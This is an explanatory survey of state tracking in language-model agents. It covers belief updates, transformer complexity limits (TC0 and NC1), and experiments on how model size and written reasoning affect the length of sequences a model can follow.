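# Do larger models, chain of thought and reasoning training fix state tracking in AI agents?

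## What state tracking is, and how an agent's belief comes to differ from the facts

State tracking is the task of working out the current state of something from its starting state and the changes since. For example, a shopkeeper can work out the current stock from the opening count, the deliveries and the sales. AI agents need state tracking because they change files, databases and web pages over many steps, and a step is safe only if the agent is right about the effects of the earlier ones. Language models, the text-predicting programs at the core of these agents, often get those effects wrong even when given the full record of events. Developers have tried larger models, reasoning written out before each action, and training that rewards such reasoning, but whether these fix the problem depends largely on what is going wrong.

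Anthropic's developer guide *Building effective agents* describes an agent as a language model that uses tools in a loop, guided by feedback from its environment. In each round the model receives an observation, may write some reasoning, and issues an action, usually a tool call such as running a command, changing a record or clicking a button. A surrounding program carries out the action and adds the result to the model's input, and the next round begins. Most agents keep no separate record of the current state. Tool outputs accumulate in the prompt among earlier actions and user messages, and the state, as *LedgerAgent* (2026) puts it, stays implicit in an ever-growing context.

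### The standard model

The mathematics of acting without a full view of the environment is older than language models. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, brought it into AI from operations research, and most work on agents still borrows their terms. Their motivating case is a robot in an office building where one corridor junction looks much like another. A state s is a complete description of the relevant facts. A transition function T(s, a, s′) gives the probability that action a turns state s into state s′. An observation function O(s′, a, o) gives the probability that the agent then receives observation o. The agent never receives s itself. It keeps a belief b, which assigns a probability to every possible state, and revises it after each step:

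b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum uses the old belief to calculate how likely each state is after the action. The factor O then weights each state by how well it fits the new observation, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. In one of their examples, an agent is in a row of four cells with the goal in the third, and is equally likely to be in any of the other three. It tries to move east, which works nine times in ten and otherwise sends it west, and it does not see the goal. The formula then gives a probability of 0.10 that the agent is in the first cell, and 0.45 each for the second and fourth.

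Once an agent has computed a belief this way, the earlier history adds nothing about the current state. The agent can therefore carry the belief forward from step to step, or discard it and work it out again from the history. Both strategies occur in language models.

For files and databases, the formula mostly simplifies to sₜ = T(sₜ₋₁, cₜ), where cₜ is the latest change, made by the agent or by someone else. Each command has a fixed effect, so anyone who knows the starting state and every change since can work out the current state. State in this narrower sense means the facts about an environment that determine what an action will do, such as which files exist and which are locked.

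A language model has no table of probabilities to inspect. Its believed state is whatever its answers or actions imply about the environment, and the word "belief" carries no more weight than that. The actual state is what is true. The state-tracking gap is how often the two differ although the agent had, or could have looked up, the information to get it right. (Research on dialogue systems uses "state tracking" for something else, as Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*, explain: there the system fills prescribed slots, and the test grades the slots. With agents the test is behaviour.)

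### Five file commands

Suppose a folder named work contains a file, report.txt, which holds the January figures, and an empty, write-protected subfolder named archive. A user asks an agent to put the figures in archive and clear the work folder. During the task, the agent keeps an empty placeholder named report.txt.

| Command | Reply | Actual state | Believed state of an agent that missed the failure |
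|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Rename report.txt to january.txt | none | january.txt (figures); archive empty | the same |
| 2. Create an empty report.txt | none | january.txt (figures), report.txt (empty); archive empty | the same |
| 3. Move january.txt into archive | permission denied | january.txt (figures), report.txt (empty); archive empty | report.txt (empty); january.txt in archive |
| 4. Delete every .txt file in work | none | no files; archive empty | no files in work; january.txt in archive |
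| 5. List work | archive | no files; archive empty | no files in work; january.txt in archive |

After the failed move, the two columns differ only in the location of one file. The agent then runs the deletion expecting to remove a placeholder, but destroys the only copy of the figures. The listing that follows does not reveal the mistake, because the folder would contain only archive whether or not the move had worked. A listing just before the deletion would have shown january.txt still in place.

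The reused name causes a separate problem. "The January figures are in report.txt" was true at the start, but after the second command, the name report.txt refers to a different file. A stale note is a written statement of the state that was true when written but has since become false. An agent that consults its own earlier text can be misled by a stale note at any time.

### Four sources of error

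An agent can lose track of january.txt in several ways, and extra computation does not help equally with all of them.

The agent may never have observed the failure. If it had sent the five commands as one script and the tool had returned only the last output, it would have seen no error message. The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a "turn off lights" command that leaves the lights on one time in ten because of network delay or a system error. Other people and programs also change things. *Ask the World Before Acting* (Song and Cai, 2026) separates facts that depend on the agent's own actions, such as whether a tool is available, from facts that can change without it, such as whether a door is open. The agent's history of actions is a fair guide only to the first kind. The paper therefore lets the agent use a step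 to check a chosen fact. In three small simulated worlds, this substantially raised the share of facts the agent had right at the end. The only model tested was GPT-4o mini, which is small and now old, but reasoning cannot supply a missing observation in any model. At most, it can lead the agent to suspect a problem and check.

An agent may also have an error message in its context and carry on as if the move had worked. Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, studied this kind of failure in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, where an agent might see a knife on a table and then search elsewhere for a knife. They collected 100 such cases from agents trained on example runs or by reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). At three points they asked the model a yes-or-no question about the overlooked fact and compared its scores for the two answers,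 after subtracting the bias of the question itself. Before the action, the scores favoured neither answer. After the action but before its result, they strongly favoured the wrong answer, and the result changed them only slightly. When the researchers appended a correct description of the current state, the model's belief flipped and success rose markedly. An aid like this, which gives the model perfect information of one kind, is called an oracle. The experiment shows that these agents could often act well once they were told the facts. It is weaker evidence of why they had failed to use those facts, because the description also put the relevant fact in plain words directly before the decision.

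Combining a new event with earlier facts takes computation, so this is where written reasoning seems most likely to help. In one small test, Fan and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash 306 questions about long conversations, with all the evidence in the prompt. It failed 36, and automated judges from two model families agreed that in 16 of those it had used a stale or incomplete version of the facts. Human annotators found fewer such cases, so 16 is an upper limit. On 50 paired questions, switching on the model's reasoning lowered accuracy from 84% to 76%. Fan and colleagues conclude that the failures don't come from a lack of reasoning, but 50 pairs are too few to show that. The difference is well within chance, and the test could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

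A third agent reads the error, notes that january.txt is still in work, and twenty commands later treats it as archived. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) tested ChatGPT on increasingly long instructions and found that two kinds of error rapidly became more common. In one, the model kept an earlier mistake. In the other, it changed a correct fact to an incorrect one although nothing in that step affected it. Only the second kind is forgetting, because in the first the model accurately remembers a false fact. Outdated notes cause similar harm in practice. *StateWise* (2026) extracted 60 candidate cases from 100 sessions with coding agents. In each, a later action depended on an earlier recorded fact, with contradicting evidence and a visible consequence. A model picked the candidates, so the count is not a failure rate. Recomputing the state from the full history can repair this kind of loss,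 but the history may no longer be available. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* explains that an agent can make hundreds of tool calls in one turn and exhaust its context window, the limit on how much text a model can handle in one call. If software then trims the record to fit, the information needed to recompute the state may be gone.

An agent may also act against a correct belief. For example, it might answer correctly that january.txt is still in work, but issue the deletion anyway. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for this behaviour in a nine-by-nine grid with a key, a locked door and a goal. The model, gpt-oss-20b, received the whole grid at every step, so memory could not be the problem. In three failures that they examined, it correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into the wall. Over 3,194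 decisions, they also estimated how much value each action lost compared with the best action under the state they decoded from the model's internal activity. Reasoning cut that loss from 0.47 to 0.27, even though the decoded state became less precise. Reasoning therefore seems to help the agent act on the information it has, even when that information is no more precise. These estimates need some caution because "value" comes from a statistical model of the agent's own preferences, which correctly predicted only 29% of unseen choices among four directions before reasoning and 45% after.

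### Environments that show the state and environments that report changes

How much an agent has to track depends on what its tools return. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* documentation explains how to let Claude models operate a desktop. A screenshot gives the model an image of the current screen, but a click or keystroke may return only a short text such as "OK", so the model must infer the effect. The documentation warns that Claude "sometimes acts as if its actions succeeded" without checking, and recommends telling it to take a screenshot after every step.

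To measure state tracking, researchers withhold direct views of the current state, such as screenshots. In ListWorld, a test environment from *LUMINA* (Rakhsha, Hehn and colleagues, 2026), the agent turns one list into a shorter one by removing items by position, and receives only minimal feedback. Each removal shifts every later item down by one, so an agent that works from the original numbering soon removes the wrong item. *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) uses a file system that reports that a file's lock has flipped but not whether the file is now locked. In both settings, the history still determines the answer, so a wrong answer is a tracking failure rather than bad luck.

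Outside the laboratory, an agent can often check the current state instead of remembering it. Kaelbling and colleagues did not distinguish actions that change the world from actions that gather information, since in general every action does some of both. The distinction is sharper with software tools. *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) relies on the fact that a read leaves the environment unchanged, so a mistaken read wastes only effort, while a change to a record can't be undone by editing the conversation afterwards. Checking before an irreversible action is therefore an easy precaution, and an agent that does so habitually may need little tracking ability.

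Looking at the environment uses up a step, though, and returns only part of the state. A plain file listing, for example, gives names but not contents. The view can also go out of date while the model is still computing. *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026) tested this with an agent that had to hit a balloon drifting across a screen at two pixels per second. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in every trial when it kept its original action, and failed in every trial when it started again from a fresher observation, because the second round of computation took too long. Long reasoning before an action would carry the same risk in any environment that keeps changing.

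### What closing the gap would mean

Scale here means model size, measured by the number of parameters, which are the adjustable numbers that training sets. Rakhsha and colleagues compared versions of the Qwen3 model with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters. Chain of thought is text that a model writes before its answer or action. Reasoning training is reinforcement learning that rewards correct results reached after a written chain of thought, and a reasoning model is one that has had this training. Chain of thought and reasoning training can be separated in practice. Rakhsha and colleagues switched off Qwen3's built-in reasoning mode and still prompted the model to reason step by step. The switch lets experimenters compare the same model with and without its built-in reasoning, without changing its parameters.

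An improvement from any of these could mean several things, the simplest being a longer run without error. Horizon length is the number of steps a model completes without error at a stated success rate, usually 50%. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, the horizon length at 50% is ln 0.5 / ln p, or about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. A small gain in accuracy per step can therefore make the horizon much longer, and a model can get most steps right but still fail nearly every task. In some of Rakhsha and colleagues' settings, more than 60% of steps were right and almost no task succeeded. The formula assumes that steps are independent, but some models show self-conditioning, a tendency to make more errors once their own earlier errors are in the context. Their real horizon is shorter than the formula gives.

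A model can get through a long sequence with a shortcut, so success on long sequences doesn't prove that it tracks state. To test for shortcuts, Fan and colleagues write small programs that each apply a simple rule, such as using the most recent mention of a fact, using the most frequent one, or repeating a stated total without recalculating it. They keep the scenarios in which at least one of these rules gives a different answer from a full replay of events. Some scenarios test for the opposite error, discarding old facts that still hold. A model that tracks state correctly should do as well on all these scenarios as on ordinary sequences of the same length.

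It should also do as well with real tools, where replies are irregular, commands sometimes only partly succeed, and other users make changes of their own. The measure there is the final state of the file system or database, regardless of how the agent reasoned.

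## What theory says a transformer can track with and without written steps

Larger models and written reasoning both add computation, but in different places. Almost all the language models behind agents are transformers, networks that process text in a fixed stack of layers. At each position in the text, a layer gathers information from earlier positions through a mechanism called attention, then runs a small calculation on the result. The layer processes all positions at the same time, using only the output of the layer below. A transformer with 60 layers therefore does 60 rounds of computation before it produces its next token (a word or piece of a word), no matter how many changes the history contains. Making the layers wider lets the model do more in each round but doesn't add rounds.

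Chain of thought lets a transformer do more computation in sequence, because each token it writes becomes input for another pass through all the layers. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses this to explain why written steps help. The model's depth limits how many operations can follow one another, and writing T tokens raises that limit to about T. Whether the higher limit matters for state tracking depends on whether a model has to work through the changes in order.

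### TC0 and NC1

Complexity theorists study that question with circuits. A circuit is a network of gates without loops, in which each gate computes a single yes-or-no value from one or more others. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the longest chain of gates from input to output, which sets the running time if the gates work in parallel. Since each circuit accepts inputs of only one length, theorists use a family of circuits, one for each length n, and study how size and depth grow with n.

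NC1 is the class of problems that such a circuit family can solve with polynomially many gates (n² or n³, say, but not 2ⁿ), at most two inputs per gate, and depth proportional to the logarithm of n. TC0 also allows polynomially many gates, but the depth must stay constant regardless of input length. Its gates may take any number of inputs, and some are majority gates, which output yes if more than half their inputs are yes. Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1, and most theorists believe NC1 contains others too.

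*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) builds on earlier proofs that a transformer without written steps can solve only problems in TC0, the class solvable by constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits with majority gates. Attention fits within this limit because it takes a weighted average over earlier positions, which such circuits can compute. According to Li and colleagues, the limit holds even if the vectors inside the model grow polynomially with the input length, so ordinary increases in width don't get around it.

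Much of state tracking falls inside TC0. The order of a shop's deliveries and sales doesn't affect its final stock, so a circuit can add them all up at once. Tracking the file locks in Mouseli and Moayedi's test is a parity problem, because a lock ends up changed only if it was flipped an odd number of times. A transformer can in principle use attention to count all of a file's flips at once and then check whether the count is odd, without computing the lock's state after each flip.

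### Eight swaps, in sequence and as a tree

The order of commands matters when they move contents between files. Suppose five files, named 1 to 5, contain the texts A to E, and each of eight commands swaps the contents of two files. Each swap is a permutation, meaning a rearrangement of the five texts, and composing all eight in order gives the final state.

| Step | Files exchanged | Contents of files 1–5 after the step | Effect of two steps | Effect of four steps | Effect of all eight |
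|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | B A C D E | | | |
| 2 | 2 and 3 | B C A D E | 2 3 1 4 5 | | |
| 3 | 4 and 5 | B C A E D | | | |
| 4 | 1 and 4 | E C A B D | 5 2 3 1 4 | 5 3 1 2 4 | |
| 5 | 3 and 5 | E C D B A | | | |
| 6 | 2 and 4 | E B D C A | 1 4 5 2 3 | | |
| 7 | 1 and 3 | D B E C A | | | |
| 8 | 4 and 5 | D B E A C | 3 2 1 5 4 | 5 4 1 3 2 | 4 2 5 1 3 |

The third column shows the obvious method, which applies the eight updates one after another. The three columns on the right reach the same answer by combining steps in a tree. Each entry in them describes what a block of steps does to any starting arrangement, by listing where each file's new contents came from. For instance, 2 3 1 4 5 means that file 1 gets the contents of file 2, file 2 gets those of file 3, file 3 gets those of file 1, and files 4 and 5 stay the same. The first round works out the four pairs of steps in parallel,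 because the entry for a pair doesn't depend on what the files contained when that pair began. The second round combines the pairs into two blocks of four, and the third combines those into one block of eight. The result, 4 2 5 1 3, turns A B C D E into D B E A C, the same answer as in the third column.

The tree still takes seven combinations, but only three rounds. Doubling the number of changes adds one round, so a million changes need 20 rounds. The method works for any system with a fixed set of possible states, because a block's effect is a list of the end state for each starting state, and that list stays the same size however many changes the block covers. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) proved that transformers can do this with a number of layers proportional to the logarithm of the sequence length.

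A transformer with a fixed number of layers can perform only a fixed number of rounds of computation, and a long enough sequence will need more. In principle, a lookup table could make up for the missing depth, but a table of every possible sequence of eight permutations of five items would need about 43 quadrillion entries.

### Why five items make the hard case

David Barrington proved in the 1980s that composing permutations of five items is as hard as anything in NC1. His proof turns a logical formula into a sequence of permutations. To compute "x and y", it uses two permutations, p and q, that give different results in different orders. The sequence applies p if x is true and q if y is true, then undoes p if x is true and q if y is true. The items end up rearranged if both statements are true; otherwise the steps cancel and the items return to their places.

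With five items, p and q can each be a single cycle through all five, and the permutation they leave behind can be another such cycle. That permutation can then serve as p or q in a larger formula, and so on. Each level of nesting makes the sequence four times as long, so a circuit of logarithmic depth becomes a sequence of polynomial length. With four items or fewer, enough levels of nesting leave every item where it started, and composing permutations of four items is in TC0. If a TC0 circuit family could compose permutations of five items, TC0 circuits could solve every problem in NC1, and the two classes would be the same.

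As of late 2026, nobody has ruled that out. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) describes the separation as widely believed but unproven. Chen, Tal and Wang (2026) list even a much weaker statement as a big open problem, that TC0 does not contain NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions take exponential time just to check. In November 2026, Anthropic published a computer-checked proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, but Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the result offers no technique for separating the traditional classes.

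The claim that a fixed-depth transformer cannot track five swapped items over unlimited lengths therefore depends on TC0 and NC1 being different. Even if they were equal, transformers might still be unable to do it, because TC0 is only an upper bound on what they can compute, and some versions of the architecture can compute much less.

### What written steps add

Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer can track any system with a fixed set of states if it writes one token per input symbol, plus one for the answer. In their construction, each token represents the state after one more change. The model has just written the previous state, and it uses attention to find the next change by counting the states written so far. It then looks up the new state with a small calculation. For the eight swaps, the model would write out the third column of the table row by row.

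Writing one token per change is enough, but a model may need fewer. If it can combine eight changes in a single pass, it only needs to write down every eighth state. That divides the number of tokens by eight, but the number still grows in proportion to the length of the history.

The same paper extends the result to general programs. A transformer can simulate t steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by writing t tokens. Each token records only what changed at that step, and attention finds the latest change at whichever location the machine reads next. With polynomially many tokens, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, those that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Li and colleagues reached a similar result with circuits. They showed that a transformer can compute anything that a circuit with T gates can by writing T tokens, one for each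 gate's output.

Writing a few tokens adds almost nothing to what a transformer can compute. Merrill and Sabharwal could not find a concrete reasoning problem where a logarithmic number of steps would help. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) explains why. Suppose a model reads 1,000 changes and writes ten binary digits before answering. It could have written only 1,024 different texts. A shallow circuit can check all of them in parallel, find the one in which every digit is what the model would have produced, and read off the answer. Logarithmically many tokens therefore leave the model inside TC0. With 1,000 digits there would be 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible texts, too many to check this way, so the argument no longer applies. A one-line remark before an action, if its length doesn't grow with the history, cannot take the model beyond TC0 on its own.

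These theorems show how many written steps are enough, but finding how many are necessary is harder. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) made the first systematic attempt, proving bounds for several algorithmic problems that are tight up to logarithmic factors. They did this partly because circuit theory seemed to overestimate what transformers can do without written steps. Parity and multiplication are both in TC0, yet transformers seem to need written steps for them in experiments. *The Scratchpad Complexity of Autoregressive Multiplication with Hard Attention* (2026) studied multiplication, also for particular idealised architectures.

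Hard attention means that each attention unit picks out one position instead of averaging over many. This makes proofs easier, but the model can no longer count in one step. Theories based on hard attention predict that transformers will struggle to tell whether most of the symbols in a string are ones, but Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) found in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* that small transformers learned to do it, even on strings longer than those in training. The lower bounds may therefore overstate how much a real model has to write when the task is mostly counting.

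### Recurrent and hybrid models

Another way to get more serial steps is to change the architecture. A recurrent model reads its input in order and updates an internal memory of fixed size at every token, so its chain of computation grows with the input even if it writes nothing. Gated DeltaNet, a recent design of this kind, stores its memory as a matrix S and updates it by

Sₜ = αₜ(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ)Sₜ₋₁ + βₜkₜvₜᵀ

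Here k is a direction in memory, v is the new content to store there, α controls how much of the old memory remains, and β controls how strongly the update overwrites it. The bracketed part can weaken or erase what is stored along k when β is between 0 and 1, and can also flip its sign if β can go up to 2. If β = 2 and k is (1, −1)/√2 on two memory slots, the bracket becomes the matrix that swaps those slots, so one update performs one swap from the table.

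*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) works out what different designs can track in principle and compares this with what they learn. It sorts state tracking into four levels by the kind of change involved. The researchers trained models with 275 million parameters on sequences of 8 to 256 changes and tested them on sequences of up to 64,000 changes. The file operations in the table are analogies.

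| Level | Kind of change | File equivalent | Trained transformers | Trained Gated DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r-trivial | set once | create a file that never changes | errors beyond training lengths | accurate up to 64,000 changes |
| aperiodic | set to a new value | overwrite a file with given text | errors beyond training lengths | accurate up to 64,000 changes |
| soluble | update from own value | add to a counter, flip a lock | errors beyond training lengths | accurate up to 64,000 changes |
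| general | copy or swap between variables | exchange two files | errors even at training lengths | accurate only at or near training lengths |

The transformers' accuracy on longer sequences depended on how they represented positions in the text. With one common scheme, they stayed accurate on the easier levels up to about ten times the training length, but without position information, accuracy began to fall as soon as sequences exceeded the training length. On the general level, Gated DeltaNet also stayed accurate up to about ten times the training length if it could flip its memory, and otherwise failed just beyond the training length. Hybrid models, which mix recurrent and attention layers, behaved much like their recurrent parts.

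Theory predicts the broad ranking correctly but not the details. A version of Gated DeltaNet that can flip its memory can in theory solve the general level at any length, but training did not find a solution that keeps working as sequences get longer. The version that cannot flip its memory did better than expected on soluble tasks. An earlier proof that this version cannot compute parity assumed exact arithmetic, and *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* gives a construction that uses rounding errors to compute it.

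The advantage also shrank when models were trained on ordinary text rather than the task itself. Olmo-3 and its hybrid version, each with 7 billion parameters, chose among five possible final states. Both did well on the easiest level but reached only about 90% on the next. On the general level, they did no better than guessing at any length. The hybrid's architecture could track swaps, but the model had not learned to do so from its general training.

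### What training produces

A proof that some setting of a transformer's parameters solves a task does not show that training will find that setting. Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge this about their own results. Altabaa and colleagues tested predictions from seven theories of what transformers can do, using small trained transformers and large language models. Predictions that a task is hard were right much more often than predictions that a task is easy, because the "easy" predictions usually rely on parameters set by hand.

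Parity is in TC0, but in one set of experiments transformers could not even fit the training data, which looks more like a failure of training than a limit of the architecture. Li and colleagues, by contrast, found that a single layer was enough to learn parity in their set-up. So whether a transformer fails on parity depends partly on how it was trained.

Chain of thought can make a solution easier to learn as well as possible to express. In Li and colleagues' experiments, transformers without chain of thought either needed many layers to compose permutations or never learned to do so, while those with it succeeded with only a few layers. The models trained on large amounts of synthetic data made for the task, so their success is evidence of what training can achieve under good conditions. Proofs about training have also started to appear. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning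 with Length Generalization* (2025) covers training that produces reasoning that carries over to longer problems. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* finds that reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer needs the right data to work.

Without written steps, trained transformers learn something like the tree. Liu and colleagues trained them to simulate many small automata (machines with a fixed set of states) and found that ordinary training can produce "shortcuts", solutions with far fewer layers than there are changes to follow. These solutions were brittle on unfamiliar inputs. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) found two mechanisms inside language models trained or fine-tuned to compose permutations. One closely resembles the tree. The other determines whether the overall permutation is even or odd, which for a series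 of swaps means counting them, then uses a tree-like process to choose among the remaining possibilities. With eight swaps of five items, the count alone cuts the 120 possible arrangements to 60.

The two mechanisms differ markedly in how robust they are, and a suitable preliminary training task could steer a model towards either. The second also shows how a model can guess better than chance without tracking anything in order, by getting the parity right. Such an answer can still put every file in the wrong place.

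### From theorems to agents

The impossibility results concern sequences of unlimited length, but agents work with finite ones. If each level of the tree took six layers (a figure chosen only for illustration), a 60-layer transformer would have ten levels, enough to track 1,024 changes without writing anything. The TC0 limit therefore cannot explain why an agent using a model of that size loses track of a file after 20 commands. More likely, the model never learned to use its layers this way, or the failure has another cause.

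The same arithmetic suggests that if a model has learned the tree, six more layers would double the length it can handle, while extra width would not increase it. Larger models are usually both deeper and wider, so a gain from scale alone does not show which change caused it.

It is also unclear how often agents meet the hard case. Ordinary commands can produce it, since three renames through a temporary name swap two files. Long runs of swaps among the same few names must be rare in office work, though, and most changes to files and databases set a value or add to one. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* offers some evidence from real code. The researchers took Python functions from CruxEval, a test of code understanding, and counted the steps at which altering a variable could change the output. The functions fell largely into two groups, with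 very many such steps or very few. The researchers conclude that the harder levels matter for everyday code. But a running total also has very many such steps, since every entry affects the sum, and totals are within TC0, so the count cannot show how much real code needs the general level.

An agent's environment is also more complicated than the systems in the theorems. The one-token-per-change result assumes a fixed set of possible states, but a file system can grow to hold any number of files, and a single command can delete hundreds of them. The Turing machine result covers memory that grows, but it counts elementary steps, so tracking such a command could take hundreds of written tokens. The theorems also assume that the input contains every change.

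Agents write something at every turn, which is an advantage the theorems leave out. An agent that notes the relevant state each time produces one written state per action without a long burst of reasoning. This works only while the notes stay in the context and remain accurate. An agent can also check the environment and restart from what it sees, so that only changes after the check add to the length of the sequence it has to track.

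The constructions also assume that every written step is correct, but in practice even rare errors limit how long a task a model can track. Format can matter too, although the theory does not account for it. In the tests of Olmo and similar models, the same sequences were much easier in one wording than when written as changes to named spreadsheet cells. Several leading models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, did well on the two easier levels, but their accuracy on the two harder ones fell to chance once inputs reached between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. The scores alone do not show whether these models wrote too few steps or made mistakes in the steps they wrote.

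## Experiments in which size and reasoning lengthen the sequences a model can follow

In theory, a transformer can follow far more changes than the ten or twenty at which trained models have often failed, so only experiments can show how many a given model can follow. In the simplest experiments, the model reads a description of a small world and a list of changes, then answers a question about the result. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar, 2025) uses three such worlds: people in a line who swap places, people who swap the objects in their hands, and rooms whose lights respond to switches. Most of the models tested date from 2023 and 2024, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

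Before any swaps, nearly every model answered correctly. After two swaps in the line, GPT-3.5, Mixtral and the smaller Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, and asking them to reason step by step helped little beyond the first swap. The larger Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) also dropped to 54% after two swaps when it answered directly, but with written reasoning it stayed between 72% and 90% for sequences of up to ten swaps. GPT-4o scored at least 96% on these sequences with or without written reasoning. Written reasoning seems to have helped most when the model could already get each step right.

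### A running sum with the plan supplied

Ten changes are too few to separate newer models, and a model can fail a longer task because it chose the wrong steps rather than because it lost track. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that gives the model the steps. The test measures execution (carrying out the steps correctly) without planning (choosing them).

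The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. In the basic version, the model receives one word per turn, adds its value to a running total, which is the state, and reports the new total. If "alarm" is worth 88, "coach" −31, "doubt" −64 and "cable" −32, the correct replies are 88, 57, −7 and −39. The words are the plan and the dictionary gives the effect of each step, so the model doesn't have to decide anything or recall anything from training.

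Sinha and colleagues score this in two ways. Turn accuracy measures whether the latest update is right, given the model's previous total. Task accuracy requires every update so far to be right. If a model wrongly replies 58 after "coach" and then −6 after "doubt", it has made only one wrong update, because −6 is correct starting from 58. Both totals are still wrong, so the model has failed the task. The horizon length is the step at which task accuracy drops below 50%.

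### How small errors limit long tasks

Suppose each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and the model never corrects a mistake. The probability of H correct steps in a row is then p multiplied by itself H times, or pᴴ. Setting this equal to the required success rate s and taking logarithms gives H ln p = ln s, and so

H = ln s / ln p

For a success rate of 50%, ln s is −0.693. Dividing this by ln 0.99 (−0.01005) gives about 69 steps, and dividing it by ln 0.999 (−0.0010005) gives about 693, the same figures as earlier. When errors are rare, ln p is almost exactly −(1 − p), so the horizon is about 0.693 divided by the error rate, and halving the error rate doubles the horizon.

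On a test of single steps, moving from 99% to 99.9% accuracy is a gain of less than one point, which is why Sinha and colleagues argue that short tests can give an illusion of slowing progress. However, a 50% success rate is a low standard for an agent that changes files. If the agent has to succeed 99 times in 100, even 99.9% accuracy per step allows only ten steps.

Small differences also compound on realistic work. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) tested models on long command-line tasks divided into segments. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed an average of 88% of the segments it reached and GLM-5.3-Flash 74%. Over six segments, that comes to 47% of runs completed against 16%. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning greatly raised success on whole tasks without improving every action. Compounding may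 explain part of that gain.

The assumption that errors are independent and equally likely at every step holds only sometimes. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) found that it fits some models' mistakes with carried digits in long additions. But *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that agents' accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third.

### Larger models last longer

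Sinha and colleagues ran the one-word-per-turn test on Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion. The models had to reply with only the total, without written reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first word. After that, larger models stayed accurate for clearly more turns, and the benefit of size showed no sign of levelling off. But even the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns. Under the formula, a constant accuracy of about 95.5% per turn gives the same horizon, so Qwen3-32B was soon getting roughly one turn in 20 wrong, despite being nearly perfect on the first word.

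The models were nearly perfect over long conversations when they only had to look up a word or only had to add two numbers. When the researchers gave them each number directly and asked for a running total, accuracy declined slowly. It declined much faster when the models also had to do the lookup. The difficulty therefore seems to come from looking up new information while keeping a total up to date. Qwen3-8B also did poorly partly because it often wrote a whole calculation, such as "39 + 51 = 90", where only the total should go, and the scoring counted this as an error.

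It isn't clear why size helps with a task that needs so little knowledge. One possibility is that larger models contain several mechanisms for the same job, whose errors partly cancel out. Sinha and colleagues tried to imitate this by sampling many answers from Gemma 3 12B and taking the most common one. Accuracy improved only slightly, even when the samples used as many tokens as written reasoning would have. Voting over finished answers may be a poor imitation of what happens inside a larger model, so this result doesn't rule out the explanation.

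Size also helps when models reason. In tests with ten words per turn, Sinha and colleagues turned on Qwen3's thinking mode and prompted Gemma 3 to work step by step. Horizon length still increased with model size. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) reports a similar trend in arithmetic, where larger Qwen2.5 models reach larger problem sizes before making their first error.

Results from other tasks are less uniform. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3 models, with thinking turned off, spot repeated entries and keep a count in a ledger of 400 records. Late in the ledger, the 8-billion-parameter model made its first mistake about repeats at a rate of 13 per thousand steps, against 1.6 for the 14-billion model and 0.5 for the 32-billion model. However, the largest model got the count wrong in two of its 20 runs, while the two middle sizes never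 did. Across the open models in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, the correlation between size and accuracy per step was 0.36, so size leaves much of the difference between agents unexplained.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

In the running-sum test, turn accuracy fell as the conversation went on. The longer context could cause this, and so could the model's own mistakes accumulating in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Any loss of accuracy when all the earlier replies are right must come from the long context, and any further loss as the share of wrong replies rises comes from the errors.

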